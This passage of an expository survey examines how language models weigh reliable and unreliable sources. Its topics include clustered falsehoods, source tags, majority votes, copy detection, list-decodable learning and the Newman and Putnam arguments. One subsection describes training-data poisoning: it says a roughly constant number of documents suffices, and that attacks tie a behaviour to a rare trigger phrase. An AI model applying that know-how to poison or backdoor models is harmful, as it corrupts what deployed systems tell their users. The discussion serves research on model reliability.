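Suppose there are A possible answers and the model has memorised the correct ones. If it uses the hidden bit, it predicts the second answer perfectly in true examples and has a loss of log₂ A bits in random ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ A. If it does not use the bit, its best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and every other answer (1 − ρ)/A. As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches H(ρ), the function that measured a reader's uncertainty about an unreliable source and here measures the uncertainty about the hidden bit. A random answer is almost never the correct one, so the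 second answer nearly always reveals whether the example is true or random, and a model that has not already inferred this has the extra loss there. The saving from using the hidden bit is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit, and falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The model can infer the hidden bit from the first answer before predicting the second, because an answer that matches the memorised one almost certainly belongs to a true example.

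Small transformers learned to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones in two phases. In the main experiment, with one layer, 512 subjects, 512 answers and 99% true examples, the model memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. At that stage, it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even when the first answer was wrong. A simple linear classifier could separate true examples from random ones using the model's internal activity only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second answer after a wrong first one. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of examples were true, and did not appear when all of them were.

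The researchers worked out that a one-layer model can do this by averaging its internal representations of the first subject and the first answer. Training makes the representations of a subject and its usual answer roughly opposite, so they largely cancel, whereas an unusual answer leaves a large remainder. The model then rescales the result to a fixed length (normalisation). If the first pair has cancelled, rescaling amplifies the signal for the second answer, making the prediction confident. A large remainder keeps that signal relatively weak, so the prediction is more spread out. Consistent with this account, the classifier could separate the two kinds of example only after normalisation.

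In this experiment, "true" means the answer that appears frequently for a subject. The model compares an answer with what it memorized, which is whatever the corpus repeated most. If the program had assigned each subject a false answer and used it in 99% of examples, training would have gone the same way, and the classifier would have labeled those falsehoods "true".

The researchers found the same two phases in transformers with two, five and nine layers trained on simple English sentences. They also tested Llama 3, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences about the languages people speak. It gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its internal activity towards the average for true sentences tended to raise that probability again. The model uses earlier errors to predict later ones, as the hypothesis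 implies, but this does not show that it learned to do so from clustered falsehoods in its training text.

Evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weak. The researchers used articles from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels whether each event in an article happened. Among events with a definite label, 2.09% had not happened. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, neither event had happened, which is about twice the rate expected by chance. The researchers call the documents news articles, but according to *MAVEN* (2020), which introduced the collection, they come from the English Wikipedia.

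A more serious problem is that the labels don't identify authors' mistakes, so the figures don't show that such mistakes cluster within articles. Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge events only by the text in front of them. In a sentence such as "the army did not attack the town", the attack counts as a false event even if the sentence is true. The figures show only that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster within articles, perhaps because some articles are about cancelled or failed events.

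### Errors that describe a second world

Random false answers make the true group easy to recognise, because only true answers repeat. The program could instead take its false answers from a second fixed list, which gives each subject one wrong answer. The researchers did not run this variant, but we can calculate what a model would gain from inferring the hidden bit.

With probability ρ, both answers in an example come from the true list, and otherwise both come from the false list. The two lists never agree, so the first answer always reveals which list is in use. A model that has memorised both lists can therefore predict the second answer with zero loss. A model that ignores which list is in use gives the true answer a probability of ρ and the false answer 1 − ρ, so its loss is H(ρ). The saving is again H(ρ), and here the formula is exact for any number of possible answers.

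The following figures are for 512 possible answers, with the loss on the second answer in bits.

| False answers | True examples | Loss without the hidden bit | Loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 5.49 | 4.50 | 0.99 |
| Second fixed list | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random | 99% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Second fixed list | 99% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The model has almost the same incentive to infer the bit with random errors as with two fixed lists, but it can learn less about truth from the fixed lists. With random errors, the true group stands out even at ρ = 0.5, because only its answers are predictable. With two fixed lists at ρ = 0.5, swapping the lists would not change the probability of the program generating any given corpus. The model can learn that there are two worlds and can tell from one fact which world a passage describes, but nothing in the corpus indicates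 which world is real.

On the road, this corresponds to a corpus in which half of the documents describe the true map and half its mirror image. Unequal shares would make one map more common but, as before, would not show which one is real. (The same symmetry appears in a more general argument about what text alone can reveal.)

The calculation shows that the hidden bit is worth learning, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The one-layer model's mechanism compares an answer with the single usual answer for its subject, and at ρ = 0.5 each subject has two usual answers. However, Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is similar, since every operator has two fixed meanings, and their network learned both meanings and which sources used each.

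### Tags that change what a model learns

In the experiments so far, a model uses clues about a source to predict the rest of the same passage. Such clues might also affect how much the model learns from the passage and later applies elsewhere. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Pythia, an existing language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

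The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the model in two stages. The first-stage text contained definitions, each linking an alias to a person such as Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, so if an alias was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the second tag never agreed with the answers, so an alias might be defined as Socrates while the answers described somebody who lived in the UK.

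The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people. Each definition had one of the two tags, and there were no questions from which the model could tell which definitions to believe. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately for definitions with the first tag. Both groups of definitions were correct by the standard of the test questions, and the model's training loss was essentially the same for both, so the difference must have come from what the model learned about the tags in the first stage. The researchers describe the effect as small but significant. They call it implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text.

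"Reliable" here means that a definition agrees with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. If those answers had described a false world, the tag that agreed with them would have counted as reliable. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories could similarly mislead a model by appearing to support one another.

The tags' effect depended on how well they predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. When definitions with each tag agreed half the time, the tag made no difference. As the tags became more predictive, the difference between how strongly the model absorbed definitions with the reliable tag and those with the unreliable tag grew. When the tags were 95% predictive, they mattered more than the evidence about individual aliases. The model more strongly absorbed definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than definitions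 that had the unreliable tag but agreed with them.

The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in other language models, in an image classifier, and weakly in a small transformer trained from scratch. It was weaker when each training step used more examples, and it depended on word order. On questions that asked for the person behind an alias, it appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name.

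The researchers included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. The gap between the two original tags may therefore reflect the model discounting the unreliable tag as much as favoring the reliable one.

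The mechanism is also unsettled. The model might look up a definition's tag when it answers a question, but in the main setup linear probes could not recover the tag from the model's activity at that point. The researchers give more weight to an explanation based on the direction of training updates. After the first stage, updates from definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with updates from the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also improve the answers. The researchers don't know what causes this alignment.

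In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it on thousands of generated documents that all presented one false claim as fact, for instance that cakes should bake at 450 °F. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the model's belief somewhat. Belief depended more on how consistent the documents were with a single description of the false world and how directly they stated the claim.

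The two results may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted which definitions would agree with other text. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source supported the same claim, so learning to distinguish between sources would not have improved the model's predictions.

Information about sources can also help in ordinary training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label placed before web documents. A model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. The tests measured general performance, so they don't show whether the model had learned to trust better sources.

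Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 models preferred information that the prompt attributed to governments and newspapers over information it attributed to individuals and social media, though repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

### What is true and what sounds true

Reliable sources may share features other than accuracy, such as a more formal style or fewer surprising claims, and a model could learn to recognise those features instead. Most of the synthetic corpora above exclude this possibility because the program generates true and false statements in the same style.

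Joshi and colleagues looked for personas in Alpaca, a chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activity on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with a score of about 65%, better than guessing. Because the model had not yet produced an answer, the researchers suggest that the probe was detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

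They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Human graders found that the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The researchers interpret this as the model switching to a truthful persona, but they note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned to favor that answer instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new material is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

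*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The study used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from the initial training of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt began with labelled examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Judging whether a claim is true and judging whether it sounds true both fit the labelled examples perfectly, but they give opposite answers on the test claims.

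The models switched repeatedly between plausibility and truth as training went on, rather than moving steadily towards truth. Such switches can be abrupt, as a related test with simple arithmetic shows. The answers in its examples ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either continue the sequence or solve the new problem. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters solved 81% of the problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

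Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the switches. The models' results on standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, stayed stable over the same period, which makes it less likely that the models kept forgetting and relearning facts about frogs and silver. The switches remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right answers, so they did not come from small changes around a cut-off. A single further training step barely changed the models' behaviour. On the sequence tests, averaging five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it.

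The researchers' explanation is that general and shallow rules compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which kind the model follows. Two findings support this. Larger models followed the general rule more often on the same tasks, although they still switched between rules on harder ones. And when the researchers continued training on text chosen to favour either the general rule or the shallow one, the model settled on that rule. But they tested this only on the arithmetic sequence, so it isn't known whether choosing the right text would also keep a model favouring truth over plausibility. For now, a test on one checkpoint is weak evidence about how the same model will behave after a few billion more tokens of training.

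## When unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones

A model that can tell two groups of sources apart may still favour the larger group when that group is wrong. Suppose only 30 of 100 sources give the correct directions between the five towns on the road. If the other 70 give wrong directions at random, each of the seven wrong answers gets about 10 votes, and the correct answer, "north", wins with 30. If all 70 give "south", it wins by 70 to 30. By the voting condition given earlier, the correct answer stays ahead as long as fewer than 30 of the 70 wrong sources, or 43%, give the same wrong answer.

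### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of sources answer a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of n. If each source is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each source is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

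Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that both conclusions are controversial. The main difficulty is the assumption of independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Real sources draw on the same books and repeat one another's mistakes.

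A standard formula shows how much this matters. Score each source 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let v be the variance of that score. The average score of n independent sources has a variance of v/n. If every pair of sources has a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n correlated sources therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which we can call the effective number:

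n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 sources count as 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 count as 4.98. The total never exceeds five, however many sources are added.

Shared evidence is one cause of such correlation. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each source is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the evidence misleads and each source is right only 20% of the time. Each source is therefore right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 sources gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more sources with the same evidence can't improve on that. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem with a similar conclusion, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

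The example also illustrates a tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe in *Jury Theorems*. The sources' errors are independent only if we consider the questions with good evidence separately from those with misleading evidence. But on the questions with misleading evidence, the sources are usually wrong, so Condorcet's theorem implies that adding more sources makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

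The effective number describes how much the average varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the example, any two sources have a correlation of 1/6, and a majority of three is right 65% of the time. Three other sources could all be right on four questions out of ten, with exactly one of them right on each of the remaining six, and each source right on two of those six. Each source is still right on six questions out of ten, and the correlation is still 1/6, but the majority is right on only four, so a reader would do better to pick one source and ignore the other two.

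### Unequal mixtures of correct and wrong solutions

Krestnikov also trained models on corpora where most solutions were wrong, in addition to the evenly split mathematics corpora described earlier. In one series, a single coherent false rule produced the errors, each problem appeared once, and the models had 3.5 million parameters.

| Solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the models favoured the false solution |
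|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

These figures come from pair accuracy, a fair measure when there is a single false rule. They are counts of problems, not probabilities. A model that matched frequencies exactly would favour the false solution on every problem once the false rule had a majority. The models favoured it less often, but this is weak evidence that they resist falsehood. When two solutions have similar probabilities, small errors in a model's estimates can easily reverse their order. Such reversals should become rarer as the majority grows, as they do in the table.

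With random errors, models of the same size still favoured the correct solution in 64% of pairs when 80% of solutions were wrong, and in 60% when 90% were wrong. With the coherent rule, they favoured the correct solution in fewer than 10% of pairs when 80% were wrong. But the 64% comes from a single run, and high pair accuracy with random errors doesn't show a preference for truth.

A second series, which used models with 86 million parameters, provides better evidence on random errors. In its corpora, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and one, two or four times with different random errors. The neutral value for the aggregate share is the correct solution's frequency.

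| Random errors per correct solution | Neutral share | Correct solution's share | Share for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct solution loses its majority but stays above its neutral share. With four errors per problem, it has 36% of the probability, and all the wrong solutions together have 64%. Even if all of that 64% went to the four errors in the corpus, they would average 16% each, less than half of the correct solution's share.

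The gap above the neutral share grows from 6 points to 16, or from 7 to 11 for solutions of equal length. Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage does not shrink as random errors become more common. This caution seems right, because each mixture had only two runs and the size of the increase depends heavily on which problems are included.

### How few documents can make a majority

These experiments use the same mixture of true and false statements for every problem, but in a large corpus the balance can differ from one question to the next. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains five accurate documents about Corwen, and someone adds twenty that all repeat the same false claim. A frequency-matching model asked about that claim gives the false answer a probability of 0.8, even though the added documents are a negligible part of the corpus.

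Researchers who study deliberate attacks on training data call such documents poison. Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to change a large language model stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. If so, the share an attacker needs falls. A thousand documents are 0.1% of a corpus of a million, but 0.0001% of a corpus of a billion.

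Many attacks of this kind attach a new behaviour to a phrase that ordinary documents hardly ever contain, so almost no other documents compete with the poisoned ones. Changing a model's answer to a common question may take many more poisoned documents, because thousands of accurate documents address it. Krestnikov's coherent false rules resemble a coordinated attack in that the errors all agree, and in most of those experiments training did not favour the truth over them.

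### Majorities and the reputation of sources

A majority can also affect questions it doesn't address, by changing which sources a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two contradictory sets of details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers wrote five texts in one style for the first set and five in another style for the second, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all of them. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements of each version.

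The model favoured the version from newspaper-style texts over the one from novel-style texts in 63.9% of statements, and over the one from social media posts in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones in 59.5%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. Larger models in the Pythia family had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

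Li and colleagues suggest that models learn these preferences because formal texts tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and began each newspaper text with the name of its source. For some of the people described, they added texts that supported A's version or B's without naming a source. For the others, the data contained only one text from A and one from B.

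The researchers tested the model on this second set of people. When A and B had equal support elsewhere, the model favoured each about half the time. When A had more support, the model favoured A's version even for people on whom the two sources were evenly matched. The effect also appeared when all the texts named the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

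The same method changed the model's existing preferences. When the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported novels by nine to one, the model favoured novels. As with the source tags described earlier, a source gains influence by agreeing with other text, whether or not that text is true. If most of a corpus describes a false world, the sources describing it could gain credibility on subjects where only the reliable minority has the right answer. Li and colleagues tested this only by fine-tuning on invented biographies, so it remains a hypothesis that models acquire preferences in the same way during their original training.

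Repetition has a similar effect when the documents are in a model's prompt, but there the number of copies can matter more than the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models two contradictory tables of facts, one from a government agency and one from a social media account, then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Change to the prompt | Average shift from the original preference | Side the models then favoured |
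|---|---|---|
| A second account provides an identical table | 33.9 points | social media |
| The same account's table appears twice | 30.0 points | social media |
| One table names two accounts as its sources | 6.2 points | government |

A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, yet it shifted the models' preferences almost as much as a copy from a new account. Two accounts named above a single table should count as two sources, but they had little effect. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. For one small model, fine-tuning combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when government and social media sources conflicted.

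These tests show that a model's knowledge about sources may not affect its answers, but they don't show that repetition has the same effect in training. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a similar gap even when models were given one reliable document and one unreliable one. The models could say which sources were better but did not consistently rely on them, although models that reasoned before answering relied on them more often.

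### Detecting copies through shared errors

If some sources copy from others, a reader can try to find the copies and discount them. Agreement alone is poor evidence of copying, because accurate sources also agree. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed looking for shared errors instead. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will rarely give the same false answer.

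Suppose every source is wrong 20% of the time on its own answers, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from another source. The model then gives these probabilities for a single question:

| Answers of the two sources | If independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | multiplied by 1.2 |
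| Same false answer | 0.04% | 16.0% | multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 36.0% | 7.2% | divided by 5 |

One shared error is stronger evidence of copying than three disagreements are against it. A shared error is much weaker evidence when few wrong answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two independent sources with these error rates are both wrong 4% of the time, and a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by only about 4. Some wrong answers are popular for reasons other than copying, so an extension of the method gives shared popular errors less weight.

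This test requires knowing which answers are false, but identifying them by vote requires knowing which sources are copies. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two problems. They estimate how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, count the votes with less weight for likely copies, and use the winning answers to improve their estimates of dependence. They repeat this until the winning answers stop changing.

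In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copy most of their answers from the third, and these three outvote the others on three of the scientists, so a simple vote gets only two right. Because the first and second sources agree on three answers, a method for detecting dependence between sources initially estimates an 87% probability that one depends on the other. Once the method identifies those shared answers as true, the estimate falls to 18%, while it stays near 100% for the three sources that share errors. A vote corrected for dependence gets four employers right, and also giving accurate sources more weight gets all five right.

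Dong and colleagues account for copying starting in the first round. If that round is a simple vote, a heavily copied source can win it, and its errors then count as true answers. The copies then appear to share only true answers, which makes the copying hard to detect.

Their method, which detects copying from shared errors, also assumes that each independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. Two false worlds described by many independent authors would break this assumption. In the road example, a reader who takes the mirror image as true will find that the accurate sources share many "errors", which the method will treat as evidence of copying. Shared errors can therefore expose copies of a mistake that the other sources contradict, but they can't establish which of two large, consistent groups is right.

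### A short list instead of one answer

When reliable sources may be a minority, a method can return several candidate answers and guarantee that one of them is good. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this idea to people rating the quality of items, such as students grading each other's essays. A fraction *a* of the raters are reliable and make independent errors. The rest can behave in any way, including colluding with full knowledge of what the reliable raters do.

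Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large group that contains at least a fraction a of all raters. Separate groups have no raters in common, so there can be at most 1/a groups of that size. The organiser can rate a few items personally and choose the group that agrees best with those ratings. In practice two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the method uses patterns across the whole table of ratings instead of comparing raters in pairs. The number of items the organiser has to rate doesn't grow with the total number of items.

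The organiser's own ratings are necessary if at most half of the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could take the reliable raters' pattern of scores and shuffle which item gets which score. The two groups would then have the same statistical structure, and only outside information could show which one was honest.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended the approach to a broad class of estimation problems. They use the term list-decodable learning for methods that return a short list containing at least one accurate answer, and semi-verified learning for the setting where a few verified data points are also available to help find that answer. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points roughly proportional to the logarithm of m.

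This can work because bad data that resembles the good data can shift the estimate only slightly, while bad data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster and produces its own entry on the list. Bad data can therefore add false candidates, but it can't remove the true one.

The accuracy of the best candidate does depend on the reliable fraction. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that about 1/a candidates are enough for one of them to have an error of at most a constant times

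σ √(log(2/a) / a),

where σ measures the spread of the good data. Reducing the reliable fraction from 30% to 10% roughly doubles this bound, and reducing it to 1% makes it about nine times as large. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that this weakness carries over to semi-verified learning, because trusted points can only select the best candidate from a list of inaccurate ones. That work looks for methods whose lists are more accurate.

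Similar guarantees exist for learning rules from labelled examples. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) covers rules that assign "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. A learner can still learn such a rule when most of the workers who supply labels are adversaries, as long as the other workers make only limited random errors and the learner has some verified data.

### Thirty reliable sources and two false worlds

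Suppose 100 sources describe the road. Thirty describe the true map, 36 describe its mirror image, in which Arden is the southernmost town, and 34 describe a road that runs from east to west, with Arden at the eastern end and every town at 52°N and 10 °C. All three worlds are internally consistent and agree with the general sentences about latitude and temperature. Each source also gives a random wrong direction 10% of the time.

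| World | Sources | Arden from Belmar | Latitude of Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 30 | north | 54° |
| Mirror image | 36 | south | 50° |
| East–west road | 34 | east | 52° |

A simple vote gives "south", and so does a frequency-matching model at a low enough temperature. More text in the same proportions would only make this result more certain.

A reader can sort nearly all the sources into the correct groups by comparing them on a few dozen questions. Two sources that describe the same world give the same direction about 81% of the time, while two that describe different worlds do so less than 3% of the time. If the reader knows that at least 30% of the sources are reliable, each of the three groups is large enough to be the reliable one, and a fourth group of that size is impossible. The list therefore contains three maps, one of which is true.

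To choose among three equally plausible maps, the reader needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of outside information. One trusted measurement of Arden's latitude is enough, since the three maps give different values. A single direction from a source known to be reliable is nearly as good. It matches the true map 90% of the time and one of the false maps about 3% of the time. The other 7% of the time it matches none of them, and the reader has to ask again. The reader would have to do the same amount of checking if each source had written a million documents.

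The number of candidate maps depends on how much the 70 unreliable sources agree with one another. If they all describe the mirror image, both it and the true map are candidates. If they give unrelated answers, no false group reaches 30 sources, so the true map is the only candidate and the reader can identify it without any verified data, even though most of the sources are wrong.

This success depends on the reader knowing that at least 30% of the sources are reliable. If the reader wrongly sets the minimum at 35%, the list excludes the true map and contains only the mirror image. A minimum of 10% is safer but allows up to ten candidates.

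Unreliable sources can also end up in the same group as reliable ones. Suppose 40 unreliable sources describe the true map correctly but all give Eskby the same false temperature. They will be grouped with the 30 reliable sources, where the false temperature will win by 40 to 30. The group's map is still accurate on almost every question, so it meets a guarantee about average error. Using a trusted measurement of Arden's latitude to choose between maps would select this one without revealing the mistake. To find it, the reader would have to check Eskby's temperature itself.

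## Why text alone may not distinguish a consistent false world from the real one

A reader who has sorted the sources in a corpus into groups still has to determine which group describes the real world. If two groups each account for half the corpus and describe worlds that differ only by a swap of names, no analysis of the text can show which world is real.

### A proof by renaming

Let P(d) be the probability that the program writes document d when it describes the true world. Let σ be a renaming, a rule that swaps certain words wherever they occur, so that applying it twice restores the original. The false documents are true documents after renaming, which means that the program writes d as a false document with probability P(σ(d)). An equal mixture of the two kinds contains d with probability

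M(d) = ½P(d) + ½P(σ(d)).

Replacing d by σ(d) swaps the two terms, because σ(σ(d)) = d. The renaming therefore leaves the mixture unchanged.

Now suppose that the world we called false is the real one. The program would still draw half of its documents from each world, so it would produce exactly the same mixture. A procedure that reads only the corpus must then behave the same way in both cases. If it picks the original world with probability a, it is right with probability a when that world is real and 1 − a when the other one is. Its average over the two cases is

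½a + ½(1 − a) = ½.

This result doesn't depend on the size of the corpus or on the method used to choose between the worlds, whether that is a vote, a trained network or a person with unlimited time. A procedure that favours one of the two worlds will look very good if that world happens to be real, but it would have favoured the same world if the other had been real.

Both hypotheses make the corpus equally probable, so by Bayes' rule reading it does not change their relative odds. The renaming also suggests that the odds were even before reading, because the two worlds contain the same number of things, obey the same laws and take equally long to describe. A reader who prefers simple worlds therefore has no grounds for choosing between them.

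The proof depends on the assumption that the program would produce the same mixture whichever world was real. This assumption fails if true documents tend to be longer than false ones, if the reader knows that certain authors are reliable, or if the documents mention something that the renaming misses. Any way to avoid the proof's conclusion has to use a difference of this kind.

Equal shares matter less than they seem to, because a majority helps only a reader who knows whether most documents are true, as with the two corpora that had opposite 70% majorities. A reader who thinks both cases equally likely is still right only half the time on average.

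### The two maps of the road

The program mirrored the road by reversing the directions, latitudes and temperatures. It could have produced the same false map by swapping only the names, Arden with Eskby and Belmar with Dunholt. Corwen, in the middle, would keep its name.

| Sentence about the true road | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Arden is north of Belmar | Eskby is north of Dunholt |
| Arden lies at 54 degrees | Eskby lies at 54 degrees |
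| Corwen lies at 52 degrees | unchanged |
| Towns further north have colder weather | unchanged |

Swapping the names twice restores the true map, so the proof applies to an equal mixture of the two maps. No procedure can determine from the text whether Arden or Eskby is the northernmost town.

The text does determine everything the two maps share. On both, Corwen is at 52 degrees, Belmar is between Arden and Corwen, and the northern towns are colder. Five towns can stand in 120 orders along a road, and the text rules out all but two.

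### A single false world, and worlds with different structures

A corpus that describes only the mirror image doesn't contradict itself, so a reader who assumes that documents are usually true wrongly concludes "south". As with a single liar, the reader lacks one bit of information, whether to believe the source or reverse it. In the mixture, assuming that documents are usually true gives no answer, because half of the documents contradict the other half.

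The two failures also produce different outputs. A frequency-matching model trained on the mixture splits its probability evenly, so a user who sees the probabilities can tell that something is unresolved. A model trained only on the mirror image gives "south" with high confidence.

Some false worlds have a different structure from the real one. For example, a false map might put every town along a road at 52°N, while the real towns lie at five different latitudes, so swapping town names can't turn one map into the other. An equal mixture of the two maps still gives the reader no evidence about which is real. But the odds before reading no longer have to be even, because the reader may prefer one kind of structure.

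Such a preference can easily favour the false map. The false east–west road can be described with one latitude and one temperature, while the true road needs five of each, so a reader who prefers short descriptions would choose the false map. If the false map instead put the five towns at irregular latitudes, the same reader would choose the true road, where the latitude falls by exactly one degree per town. A prior about structure is reliable only to the extent that the real world has that structure.

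### Newman, Putnam and what structure leaves open

A version of this problem predates language models. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only the structure of that world would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

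Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, the pattern of acquaintance in a group has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between every two people who know each other. Suppose we know only that some relation gives the world a structure W. Any collection with the right number of members fits this description, because we can pair its members with the dots in a diagram of W and define a relation that holds wherever the diagram has a line. We therefore know only how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* draws out the awkward consequence that observation could still discover only the number of things.

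In the road example, "some relation arranges these five towns in a line" is true of any five things in any order. It becomes informative when we say which relation we mean, such as being further north. The proof by renaming left only two orders because we assumed the reader knew what "north" meant.

*Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that a defender of structural knowledge can answer Newman by restricting which relations count and taking them "in intension", that is, by what they are and not merely by which things they connect. This reply seems harder to use for a learner that has only text, because the learner would first need a way to know which relation a word such as "north" expresses.

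In Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, the sentences stay the same but the words refer to different things. Suppose "Arden" refers to Eskby and "Belmar" to Dunholt, the other names change to match, and "is north of" means "is south of". Then "Arden is north of Belmar" is still true, because Eskby is south of Dunholt. The two changes cancel out, and if we reinterpret the other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives a more extreme case in which "cat" refers to cherries.

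Putnam aimed the argument at metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our descriptions and that even an ideal theory of it might be false. If truth requires words to refer to particular things, but the truth of all our sentences doesn't determine what those things are, the realist needs something else to fix reference. Otherwise reference would be radically indeterminate, a consequence that Putnam used against the realist but did not accept himself.

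*Putnam's Paradox* contrasts this with the ordinary way of introducing new words, which is to describe what they refer to. That works well when we already have a language whose words have fairly definite references, but it fails when we try to introduce a whole language at once, because there are no older words to describe anything with. A model trained from scratch on text is in that position.

### Equally coherent rivals

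A coherence theory of justification holds that beliefs are justified if they fit together well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the alternative systems objection, which is that for any coherent system of beliefs there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough, all of them would be justified.

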